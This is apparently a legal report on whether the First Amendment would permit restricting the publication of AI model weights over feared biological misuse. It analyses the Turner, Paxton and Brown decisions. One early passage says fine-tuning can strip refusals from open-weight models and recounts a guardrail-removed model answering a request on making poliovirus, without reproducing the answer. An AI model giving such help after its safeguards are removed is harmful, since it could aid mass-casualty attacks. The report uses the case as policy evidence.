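# Predicted Catastrophic Misuse and the First Amendment: How Much Evidence Could Justify Restricting the Publication of AI Model Weights

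## The legal tests and the publication in dispute

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, but courts let a government restrict speech to prevent harm if it can justify the restriction. How much it has to prove depends on the kind of law and, to some extent, on who predicts the harm. Usually the harm has already happened somewhere, so it can be measured. Proposals to stop companies from publishing powerful AI models are harder to judge, because their supporters want to prevent a catastrophe, typically a biological attack, before it happens for the first time. A court would have to rely on forecasts, experiments and expert opinion.

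### What publishing weights involves

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model and alter it. The leading American companies have traditionally kept their weights on their own servers and sold access over the internet, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some of these models need specialized hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones, including the Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen models, are Chinese.

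A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious requests, close an account, repair a flaw or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies that others download. Taking down the original download page leaves those copies on machines that the developer cannot reach and mostly does not know about. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat this loss of control as one of two basic problems with open release, along with users' ability to get past the safeguards.

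Safeguards on current open-weight models are often, though not always, easy to remove. Some are separate programs that screen questions and answers on the developer's servers, so they are not included when someone downloads the weights. Others come from training the model to decline certain requests. Those refusals are stored in the weights, which the downloader can change through further training, known as fine-tuning. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that removal sometimes takes only minutes. He also points out that fine-tuning can strip safeguards from closed models, so the difference is partly one of degree. Hedlin thinks American researchers could find ways to remove dangerous capabilities from a model before release and to build guardrails that are hard to remove.

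MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked an open-weight Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not whether its answer would have helped anybody. That depends on biological uplift, which is how much better people do at a biological task with an AI model than with the other resources they already have, such as the internet. For example, if 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise using the internet, and 40 out of 100 similar novices complete it using the internet and a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If 30 people in each group succeed, the uplift is zero, even if the model's answers were fluent.

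Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with existing models, publications and tools. A model could give novices a large uplift over what they could do with the internet alone and still pose little marginal risk, if an equally capable model has been available for download since the previous month.

### Levels of scrutiny

How strictly a court reviews a law challenged under the First Amendment depends largely on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law singles out speech for its topic or message, while a content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume, applies whatever the speaker is saying.

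Rational basis review, the most lenient test, governs laws that do not restrict protected speech, such as ordinary business regulation. The challenger has to rule out every legitimate purpose the law might conceivably serve, so a court in doubt upholds the law. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), a dispute about cable television rules, the Supreme Court said a legislature may act on rational speculation without data. If weights were not speech, a plausible account of how a published model could contribute to a pandemic would probably be enough to uphold a ban.

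Any stricter test is called heightened scrutiny, and it requires the government to justify the restriction. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral restrictions. The government must show that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The test comes from United States v. O'Brien (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card. According to *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), appeals courts applying this test have given regulators considerable room to punish the spreading of instructions for tax evasion or drug manufacture.

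Under this test, the government must consider milder measures, but it does not have to choose the mildest. Massachusetts lost McCullen v. Coakley (2014), a challenge to its 35-foot buffer zones outside abortion clinics, because it had not shown that it seriously tried less intrusive tools. Where the evidence is uncertain, the result depends on how far the judges trust the legislature's predictive judgment about a harm that has not yet happened. Turner Broadcasting v. FCC is the leading case for trusting a reasonable one.

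Strict scrutiny applies to content-based restrictions. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that it chose the least restrictive means of serving it. The government lost under this test in United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group (2000). Congress had required cable operators either to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or to show them only late at night. Households could already ask their cable company to block such a channel, and the government could not prove that this option, properly advertised, would fail. Uncertainty counts against the government, most plainly in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, where California could not prove that violent video games harm children. Yet Paradis notes that strict review has not always been fatal to national security laws, and in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project the Court combined demanding review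 with considerable respect for the executive's forecasts.

A separate body of law covers prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication. If weights are speech, a requirement to get approval before releasing them would be a prior restraint. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish classic prior restraints, such as an order classifying research, from administrative ones, such as a licensing procedure. Courts presume the classic form unconstitutional unless the government demonstrates a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing scheme for model release as administrative and probably to allow it. Nobody has yet brought such a case, and a developer would argue that the scheme is a classic prior restraint.

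The burden of proof matters well before trial. In Ashcroft v. ACLU (2004), on a law against online material harmful to minors, the Supreme Court reasoned that because the government would carry the burden at trial, it also had to carry it when the challengers asked for a temporary order blocking the law. For model weights, the ruling on that temporary order may be the only one that matters. If a judge suspends a ban for a month and the developer publishes, the government cannot recall the copies even if it later wins. If the ban stays in force during two years of litigation, hardly anyone will still want the model by the time the developer wins the right to publish it.

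### Three questions about the harm

Arguments over open release tend to treat three questions as one, though each needs its own evidence. The first is whether the harm is real, meaning whether someone could carry out a catastrophic biological attack and how likely that is. The second is whether the speech causes the harm, meaning whether publishing the weights makes an attack more likely. The third is whether the restriction would reduce the harm.

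Let *p*₀ be the chance of an attack in a given period if a model's weights stay private, *p*₁ the chance if the developer publishes them, and *p*_b the chance if the law forbids publication but thieves, leakers or foreign developers may still spread the same capability. Whether the harm is real depends on how bad an attack would be and whether any of these chances is big enough to worry about. Causation concerns *p*₁ − *p*₀, the amount that publication adds to the chance of an attack. The value of the ban is *p*₁ − *p*_b. Since a ban can hardly do better than keeping the weights private, its value is at most *p*₁ − *p*₀ and may be much less.

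Someone can therefore accept the danger and still doubt that publication would cause it. They might think that engineered pandemics are among the worst risks, but that attackers are held back by a lack of laboratory skill that no chatbot supplies. Causation is also harder to establish here than between a loudspeaker and a neighbor's lost sleep, because the harm depends on another person committing a crime.

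One can just as consistently grant both and doubt the remedy. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would bind only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on rented servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of those. He concedes that it cannot easily reach facilities abroad. Their disagreement is entirely about *p*_b, so neither a better experiment on uplift nor a better estimate of how many people a pandemic might kill would settle it.

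### Whether weights are speech

Lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech and whether a ban on releasing them would be content-based. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment does not generally cover weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, he reasons, whereas weights are machine instructions made up of billions of numbers that even a specialist cannot read. Paradis answers that a language model encodes a body of human writing which its makers selected and arranged, and that the etchings on a CD-ROM are unreadable too. On his view, a law aimed at the size, development or dissemination of language models regulates pure speech and must survive strict scrutiny. Rozenshtein accepts that someone might occasionally release weights to make a point, for example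 against AI regulation, and for that case he describes the intermediate test. Whether a ban is content-based would also depend partly on its wording. A rule for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power looks content-neutral, while one that applies to models because of the information they can give users about pathogens looks content-based. The government would reply that even the second rule regulates what the model does, and the Second Circuit accepted an argument of that type in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), which concerned code for unlocking DVDs.

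The most recent appellate ruling on computer code makes First Amendment coverage harder to claim. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes design files for 3D-printed guns, challenged a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and some neighboring states, ruled against the company. According to Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review the case, the judges held that coverage of code "cannot be assumed" and listed five things to examine: the code's technical nature, its use, the participants, the purpose and the message. They expressly declined to follow Junger v. Daley (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit had treated source code as covered, and dismissed the case without applying any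 level of scrutiny. This is the losing side's account, and a party seeking review has a strong incentive to emphasize conflict between courts. Still, if a gun file that people can open and study fails the inquiry, model weights, which are billions of numbers that people can't read, might well fail it too.

As of early December 2026, the Supreme Court had not decided whether to take the case (No. 26-184). New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24, and the state filed its brief in opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). Such a request usually means that at least one justice wants a closer look, but the Court may still decline to hear the case.

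The rest of this report assumes, for the sake of argument, that publishing model weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. If it were not, a ban would ordinarily face only rational basis review, and the quality of the evidence would hardly matter.

### Open release under current law

As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to forbid American developers from publishing model weights. The closest federal measure is a voluntary program in which companies show advanced models to the government before release. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the program, reported that it covers only closed models and expressly does not restrict open models already released. A day later, Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open models. The White House had not published the program's text by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The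 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*), so accounts of its exact reach depend on unnamed sources.

Export controls have not restricted the open release of model weights so far. A January 2025 rule on the weights of the most advanced models exempted models whose weights were already widely available, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the June 2026 export order against Anthropic concerned two models that the company hosted itself.

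Congress and the administration are weighing further steps. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November, the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, in part to avoid imposing new restrictions (Reuters, 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). On December 2, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to preserve this access, which suggests that the law had not already taken it away.

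State law is less certain, because confirming that no state restricts open release would require a survey of fifty legal codes. California came close to a restriction with SB 1047, which covered the development and release of very large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but does not forbid them to release weights. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's disclosure rules.

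## Legislative predictions under intermediate scrutiny: Turner Broadcasting

The Supreme Court's two Turner Broadcasting decisions, in 1994 and 1997, concern a 1992 law that protected local television stations from cable companies. No lives were at stake, but Congress had restricted speech based on a forecast, and the Court had to decide how much evidence such a forecast needs. Judges still start from its answer when they review a content-neutral law.

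### The must-carry rule

In the early 1990s, local television stations broadcast free to anyone with an antenna and earned most of their revenue from advertising. But over 60 percent of households with a television had cable, and Congress found that most subscribers did not or could not receive broadcasts any other way. A station that the local cable system did not carry therefore lost much of its audience and the advertising revenue that depended on it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Congress held three years of hearings on the cable industry before it passed the Cable Act over a presidential veto.

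The act's "must-carry" provisions required all but the smallest cable systems to carry local stations that requested it. A system with more than 12 channels had to set aside up to a third of them for commercial stations, and a separate rule covered public stations. With few exceptions, operators could not charge stations for carriage.

Congress wrote its prediction into the statute. Most cable operators had a local monopoly and increasingly competed with broadcasters for advertising, so Congress thought they had the power and the motive to drop local stations. It predicted that without a rule, operators would drop more stations or move them to worse channel positions. The stations would then lose revenue, and free local television would be in serious jeopardy. This would mainly hurt the 40 percent of Americans without cable, who depended on those stations.

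Cable operators and programmers challenged the law, which took some programming choices away from the operators and left the programmers fewer channels to compete for. Five justices held that the law was still content-neutral, and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, because it favored stations for how they transmit their programs and not for what the programs contain.

### How much proof a forecast needs

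Justice Anthony Kennedy set out the evidentiary test in a part of the 1994 opinion that only three other justices joined. A government defending a restriction on speech must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the restriction will relieve it "in a direct and material way". The usual limit on how much speech the law may burden also applies.

Kennedy applied the test to anticipated harms as well as past ones, so a harm that has not yet happened counts as "real" if the government has grounds for expecting it. He wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictive judgments but must make sure that Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence. They may not weigh the evidence afresh or replace Congress's forecast with their own.

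Substantial evidence is a modest standard that courts also use to review the decisions of government agencies. It requires enough evidence that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if another would reject it. Suppose one competent economist predicts that a tenth of local stations will close and another predicts that hardly any will. Congress may act on the first forecast, and a judge who finds the second more convincing must still uphold the law if it passes the rest of the test.

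Kennedy also quoted an earlier appeals court decision that required the government to offer "either empirical support or at least sound reasoning". A government with little data would rely heavily on the "sound reasoning" option. In Turner itself, however, reasoning was not enough when the case first reached the Court, which sent it back for more evidence.

### Why the case went back

The trial court had upheld the law by summary judgment, ruling without a trial because it saw no real dispute about the important facts. Justice Kennedy and the three justices who joined him thought many of those facts were in dispute. They divided the forecast into two claims: that cable systems would refuse to carry significant numbers of stations, and that those stations would then deteriorate substantially or fail.

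For the first claim, the government relied on a 1988 survey by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), taken when no must-carry rules were in force. About 20 percent of cable systems said they had dropped or refused to carry at least one local station. About 23 percent of operators had moved a local station to another channel position, mostly for marketing reasons. Kennedy noted that the record did not show when the stations were dropped or how many were soon restored.

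The evidence for the second claim was weaker still. Nobody had identified a local station that had gone bankrupt, given up its license, cut back its broadcasts or lost serious revenue because of a cable company. Cable systems had for several years been free to drop stations, so one would expect the broadcasters to be able to name some that had been harmed.

The four justices also knew too little about the burden on speech. They could not tell how many cable programs would be dropped or how far operators could make room on unused channels. The trial court had made no findings about less restrictive ways to protect the stations. The Court therefore sent the case back for more facts. Justice John Paul Stevens would have upheld the law at once, but he voted to send the case back because otherwise no outcome would have had five votes.

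Three years of hearings, detailed findings and a survey that supported half of the forecast were not enough. Because courts defer to Congress's predictions, Congress did not have to prove its forecast, but the government still needed some evidence for each step of it.

### The larger record

In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (O'Connor, 1997) describes much of the majority's evidence in order to attack it. By then the parties had added expert analyses, sworn statements and accounts from individual stations. One analysis suggested that in 1992 the typical independent commercial station was not carried by cable systems serving 47 percent of the subscribers in its local market. The figure for the typical noncommercial station was 36 percent. A study of public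 television found that cable systems had not restored most of the stations they dropped, which partly filled a gap in the 1988 survey.

The majority now also had evidence of harm to stations. As O'Connor reports, it cited the bankruptcies of 23 independent stations, along with stations that said they had cut their operations or lost revenue after cable systems dropped or moved them. It also described a motive for dropping stations. Systems serving 70 percent of subscribers had ownership ties to cable programmers, whose channels they might prefer to a local broadcaster's.

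The majority acknowledged contrary evidence. During the years without must-carry rules, 263 new stations had gone on the air and broadcasters' advertising revenue had grown. Cable systems had voluntarily carried the stations that accounted for nearly all measurable viewing in homes without cable. The majority did not consider this evidence decisive, because the question was whether Congress had reached a reasonable conclusion based on substantial evidence, not whether that conclusion was correct or whether the justices endorsed the economic theory behind it.

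The burden on speech turned out to be small. Broadcasters had gained 5,880 cable channels because of the law, and operators had already been carrying them voluntarily on another 30,006. According to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory, nearly 95 percent of cable operators did not have to drop any programming, and operators nationwide still carried 99.8 percent of their earlier programming. Broadcasters would probably have lost most of the 5,880 channels without the law, so the majority treated that number as a measure of both the benefit and the burden, and concluded that the law was narrowly tailored.

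The five justices in the majority disagreed about the harm the law addressed. Justice Stephen Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote, declined to rely on the theory that cable companies were trying to stifle competition. He thought it was enough that the law preserved a rich mix of programs for people without cable.

### O'Connor's dissent

O'Connor first objected to the level of scrutiny. The government had defended must-carry as a way to keep "quality" local programs on the air, such as those of a Spanish-language station, and she thought this preference for certain content called for strict scrutiny. But she spent most of her opinion arguing that the evidence was insufficient even if intermediate scrutiny applied. She accepted that judges owe deference to Congress's predictions, but wrote that they must also ask whether the findings are reasonable and whether the law fits them.

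She first questioned whether cable companies had a motive to drop local stations. Much of the testimony that they favored their own channels came from broadcasters' lobbyists and others who were now defending the law in court. Congress had also already capped the number of channels that a cable system could give to programmers it partly owned, and it could have lowered the cap. She also doubted that cable companies would drop stations to win their advertising. According to figures from the government side's own expert, most large cable systems got between one and five percent of their revenue from advertising and most of the rest from subscriptions. She thought such a company was unlikely to risk losing subscribers by dropping a popular station, especially since the station's advertisers might move to another broadcaster.

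The numbers on dropped stations did not persuade Justice O'Connor because they did not measure viewership. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission had found in 1991 that the stations missing from cable were mostly distant stations that duplicated a network's programs, or local ones with few viewers. An expert for the cable companies calculated that the typical subscriber's system carried the local stations that accounted for 97 percent of viewing in homes without cable. The government had the burden of proof and offered no competing measure.

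She also doubted that the law would cure the harm the government described. An expert on the government's side counted dropped stations, weighting each drop by the number of subscribers it affected. By that measure, two-thirds of the drops in place in mid-1992 remained in mid-1994, some 19 months after the new rules took effect. She reasoned that the absence of those stations from cable was a weak justification for must-carry if the rules did not bring them back.

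O'Connor then examined the stations said to have been harmed. The 23 bankrupt stations were apparently all new, and start-ups fail for many reasons. Some of the others that claimed harm had done fairly well, including an ABC affiliate whose net revenue rose by $3.8 million between 1986 and 1992. She also checked the markets in which stations had reported losses. New York had 14 commercial stations in both 1987 and 1992, and Salt Lake City went from five to eight. Across the country, 499 of 504 local markets had at least as many commercial stations in 1992 as in 1987.

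She called the majority's reasoning about the fit between the law and its purpose circular. The majority measured the law's benefit by counting the stations the law had added, a method that would make almost any statute look narrowly tailored. She argued that Congress could have addressed any concern about unfair competition by requiring cable systems to lease channels to broadcasters and independent programmers at regulated rates, and any concern about weak stations by subsidizing them.

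The count of stations is her best evidence, but a station can cut its news staff for years before it closes, and Congress was predicting what would happen as cable kept growing. Still, those five years were the closest thing to a test of the forecast, and broadcasters generally did well during them. If the record in Turner was sufficient, a government can win under intermediate scrutiny even when much of the past evidence points against its forecast, as long as a reasonable person could interpret that evidence as supporting it.

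### The case for deference, and against it

Kennedy gave two main reasons for deferring to Congress. First, legislators often have to act on deductions for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable", because the events they want to prevent have not happened yet. Second, Congress is better equipped than a court to collect and assess large amounts of data on a complicated subject. It can hold hearings for years and call any witness, whereas a judge mostly sees what the parties file. For the same reasons, Kennedy added, Congress does not have to compile the kind of formal record that courts expect from an agency.

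The second reason for deference is the weaker of the two when the legislature has not used its advantage. O'Connor thought Congress had not used it in Turner when assessing one alternative to must-carry, a switch that lets cable subscribers change to an antenna. Her dissent points out that nearly all the data on the switch's shortcomings came from about six years before the law. In her view, deference on fast-changing technology does not extend to judgments that rest on plainly outdated information.

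Some legal scholars would defer less than the Court did. In *Proactive Legislation and the First Amendment*, the law professor Stuart Minor Benjamin (2000) examined calls for governments to regulate new technologies before any harm has arisen. He argues that courts should presume such a law invalid if it restricts speech, since nobody can know whether the harm would have come about. He treats Turner as a pure example of legislating in advance. That is a little too strong, because cable operators had already dropped some stations, although the wider decline was only a prediction.

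His exception is relevant to catastrophes. The government could overcome the presumption if substantial and effectively irreparable harm were likely, but the court would have to reach that conclusion independently. He does not favor more deference when the stakes are highest, because he sees no reason to trust either legislatures or courts to predict such events, and he would rather have both check the prediction.

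Burstein, in *Towards a New Standard for First Amendment Review of Structural Media Regulation*, comes to the opposite conclusion. He observes that lower courts applying Turner consistently gave legislatures and agencies less deference, and he thinks courts are wrong to review economic judgments so closely when technology and markets change quickly. Lee, in *Manipulating Legislative Facts*, doubts that the Supreme Court follows any settled principle on deference. He finds that its deference under intermediate scrutiny varies with the perceived importance of the speech, the size of the burden and the medium. If he is right, Turner's formula alone gives a court little guidance on how closely to review a legislature's judgment.

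### How far Turner reaches

Turner involved a content-neutral law, and in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association the Court later refused to extend Turner's deference to a content-based one. For Turner's standard to apply to a ban on releasing model weights, the government would first have to persuade the court that the ban was content-neutral.

A government defending a restriction on model weights would also lack the kind of history that Congress had. Cable companies had been free to drop stations for several years, so both sides could count the dropped stations and look up what became of them. Congress was predicting the continuation of a process already under way, and each step could be traced in company accounts. There is no such record of pandemics caused by published model weights. Researchers can measure some of the earlier steps, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory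 work. But in 1994 the government also had evidence for an early step and none for the later one, and the Court sent the case back.

A ban on releasing weights would also be a heavier burden than must-carry, because it would stop publication entirely, while must-carry took up a small share of the cable industry's channels. The majority in 1997 could call the law narrowly tailored partly because so few operators had to change anything.

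Finally, a mistake about cable television would have been fairly minor and reversible. If Congress had overestimated the danger, it could have repealed the law, and cable operators could have put other programming on the channels. If it had waited too long, some stations would have closed, but investors could have started others later. Turner therefore gives little guidance on a harm that is much less likely than the decline of local television but far worse and impossible to undo.

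### Evidence in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, decided on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court showed how little evidence intermediate scrutiny can require. The case concerned a 2023 Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority held that Texas "readily" met the test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

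The majority relied mostly on custom. According to the syllabus, the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary of the opinion, states have long required proof of age from people who buy sexual material in person, and Texas had adapted this practice to the internet. Many pornographic websites and other industries already used the permitted methods, such as checking government identification. The Court did not require Texas to show how much the checks would reduce the sexual material children see, or to provide the kind of step-by-step support for a forecast that had occupied the parties in Turner for years.

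The challengers argued that other measures would protect children better and that children would still find sexual content elsewhere online. The Court rejected both arguments. It cited TikTok v. Garland, decided five months earlier, for the principle that a state does not have to address every source of a harm. It also reasoned that Texas could choose age checks even though filtering software on children's devices might work as well or better. The availability of the same kind of software had counted decisively against a federal law in Ashcroft v. ACLU, and the outcomes differed mostly because the Court applied strict scrutiny in that case.

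The U.S. Supreme Court called intermediate scrutiny deferential but important, because it keeps legislatures from using a respectable purpose to disguise the suppression of speech. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, would have applied strict scrutiny, though she thought a law like this one might well pass it.

The decision's reach is uncertain. On the narrow reading described by the Congressional Research Service, it covers only age checks for material that is obscene for minors. On the broad reading, a law aimed at unprotected speech would get intermediate scrutiny even if it singles out content, as long as it burdens protected speech only incidentally. Supporters of a ban on releasing weights might invoke the broad reading by arguing that the ban's real target is help with crime. They would still have to overcome the majority's distinction between burdening protected speech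 and banning it. An adult in Texas can reach the website after showing identification, whereas a ban on publishing weights would keep the weights from everyone. Courts also have no long tradition of such bans to rely on in place of evidence.

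## Proof of causation under strict scrutiny: Brown

In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), California defended a law that restricted the sale of violent video games to children. It asked the Supreme Court for the same deference that Congress had received in Turner, arguing that its legislators could reasonably predict harm even though psychologists disagreed about the evidence. The Court refused because the law restricted speech based on its content. California therefore had to prove that the games harm children, and it failed to do so.

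### California's law

California's 2005 law prohibited selling or renting a violent video game to anyone under 18 and required an "18" label on the package. Violators faced a civil fine of up to $1,000, according to the opinions in Justia's *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011). The law covered games that let a player kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, but only if they also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors, offended community standards and lacked serious value for minors. Adults could still buy any game, and parents, aunts and uncles could buy one for a child.

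The video game and software industries sued before the state could enforce the law, and the lower courts blocked it. The Supreme Court affirmed by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion for five of the seven.

California had modeled its law on a New York statute against selling sexual material to minors, which the Court had upheld in Ginsberg v. New York (1968). New York had needed very little evidence because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, so the legislature's belief that the material harmed children only had to be "not irrational". California hoped the same rule would apply to violent video games. Scalia replied that a legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that the speech does more harm than good, as the Court had held a year earlier in a case about videos of animal cruelty. He added that the country had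 no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and gave the example of Hansel and Gretel, who kill their captor by baking her in an oven. The games therefore had full First Amendment protection, and California had to satisfy strict scrutiny.

### Why Turner did not help California

Under strict scrutiny, California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. It conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that it did not have to, because under Turner a legislature may predict such a link based on competing studies.

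Scalia rejected the argument because Turner had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, and California's burden was much higher. Since the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", he wrote, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

The party that bears the risk of uncertainty loses when the evidence does not settle the question. Suppose half of the competent studies find that violent games make children more aggressive and the other half find no effect. The legislature may act on the first half under Turner, but under Brown the state loses, and the judge does not have to decide which studies are right.

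The majority also applied this rule to the other justices' doubts. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, admitted that he could not say whether the studies supporting California were correct. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that he was not sure that playing a violent game is the same kind of experience as reading about violence. Scalia replied in a footnote that if Alito was unsure whether the difference mattered under the Constitution, California had plainly failed strict scrutiny.

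The footnote refers to the "degree of certitude" that strict scrutiny requires but does not specify how high it is. Under Brown, a government will lose if the evidence is evenly divided, but it is unclear whether it would win if, say, nine studies in ten supported its position.

### How the majority read the studies

California relied mainly on the work of the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. Scalia noted that every court to consider these studies had rejected them. He quoted the appeals court's finding that nearly all of the research showed correlation, not causation, and that most of the studies had serious flaws that their authors admitted. Children who play violent games might get into more fights because the games make them aggressive, because aggressive children prefer violent games, or because a lack of supervision at home leads to both the playing and the fighting.

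Even where the studies found an effect, Scalia thought it was tiny. Some children felt more aggressive or made louder noises in the few minutes after playing a violent game. In one study, children who had just played such a game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore", and Scalia wrote that preventing this was not a compelling state interest.

The effects were also no larger than those of other media. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that violent games and violent television had about the same effect on children. He also acknowledged that researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, looked at a picture of a gun, or played Sonic the Hedgehog, which is rated suitable for everyone.

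Scalia overstated his objection about correlation. Breyer cited experiments that randomly assigned some children to a violent game and others to a nonviolent one, and such comparisons do test causation. Scalia's objection to what the experiments measured was stronger. A few minutes of irritability is very different from an assault, and a court would have had to guess how often one leads to the other. Researchers who study dangerous outcomes usually face this problem because they cannot let the harm occur.

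The comparison with cartoons raises the same issue as marginal risk. Scalia was willing to assume that the games had some effect on children's feelings of aggression, but that did not justify restricting them, since children could get the same effect from Saturday morning television.

### What the law left out

A law is underinclusive if it does not restrict other sources of the harm it is supposed to prevent. California had not restricted cartoons or pictures of guns, although its own leading expert thought they had the same effects as violent games. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive" and said this alone was enough to defeat it.

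Scalia treated the omissions as evidence about California's motives. Legislators who wanted to protect children from media that make them aggressive would be expected to do something about television too. Singling out video games raised the suspicion that they disliked the games or the people who sold them. The exception for relatives raised further doubt about how serious the state thought the danger was. A child could have any game if a parent, aunt or uncle approved, and the law did not require anyone to check that the adult was related to the child. He wrote that this was "not how one addresses a serious social problem".

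Breyer saw nothing suspicious in the exception. He reasoned that California wanted both to protect children and to support their parents, so it made sense to give parents the final say. He has a point, and legislatures often deal with one part of a problem at a time for ordinary political reasons. Courts usually accept this under intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton. But under strict scrutiny, a government that bans one source of a danger should expect to explain why it left the others. A ban on American weights would raise this problem because it would leave foreign ones available.

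California also defended the law as a way to help parents control what their children play. The industry already had a voluntary rating system, and the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2009 that game sellers restricted children's access better than the film and music industries did. About 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy games rated for older players. Scalia thought that closing this "modest gap" could hardly be a compelling interest. He compared it to the roughly 18 percent of retailers in one study that still sold alcohol to minors, and added that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goals. That is reasonable for video game sales, but reducing the chance of a pandemic by a percentage point would be worth much more.

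As a way to help parents, the law was also overinclusive, because it restricted children whose parents did not mind the games.

### Alito's caution

Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. It relied on community standards for judging violent entertainment, and he doubted that Americans had settled on any. He would have left open whether a better-drafted law could survive.

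He also criticized the majority's approach to new technology. He wrote that judges should try to understand it and not assume that it is basically the same as something familiar. They should also not be quick to dismiss the judgment of legislators, who may be better able to assess its effects on society, some of which may become clear only with time. He expected games to become nearly indistinguishable from film and described vests that would let players physically feel what happened to their characters.

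Scalia answered that the studies did concern this new technology and had failed to show that it was harmful. That is a fair answer about the games children were playing at the time, but it does not address Alito's concern about the games that would come next. If a technology changes quickly enough, people will be using a very different version by the time researchers publish their results.

### Breyer's deference

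Breyer would have upheld the law, and he claimed to do so under strict scrutiny. He asked whether the law served a compelling interest and whether a less restrictive measure would work at least as well. But he did not want to apply the test mechanically, so he also weighed the harm to speech against the law's benefits. He considered the harm modest, since a child who wanted a violent game only had to get an adult relative to help.

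Justice Breyer, in dissent, found much more support in the research than the majority did. The research included studies that followed children over time, randomized experiments, surveys, brain imaging and analyses that pooled earlier results. He gave particular weight to statements by professional associations. In 2000, six medical and psychological organizations had said that the research pointed overwhelmingly to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. They added that violent games might have a more severe effect than television, though games had been studied less. In 2009, the American Academy of Pediatrics reported that heavy exposure to violent games had increased physical aggression in as little as three months.

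Two appendices to Justice Breyer's dissent list studies that support the claim of harm and studies that do not. Breyer acknowledged that experts disagreed and that he, like most judges, lacked the training to say who was right, so he would have deferred to the legislature. He pointed out that the Court had deferred to Congress in Turner and, while applying strict scrutiny, to the government's national-security judgments in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project.

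Scalia and Breyer both accepted that strict scrutiny applied and that judges were poorly placed to settle a scientific dispute. Breyer concluded that judges should therefore trust the legislature, and Scalia that they should rule for the speaker. Scalia also objected that most of Breyer's research was outside the record, so the parties had never been able to test it in court.

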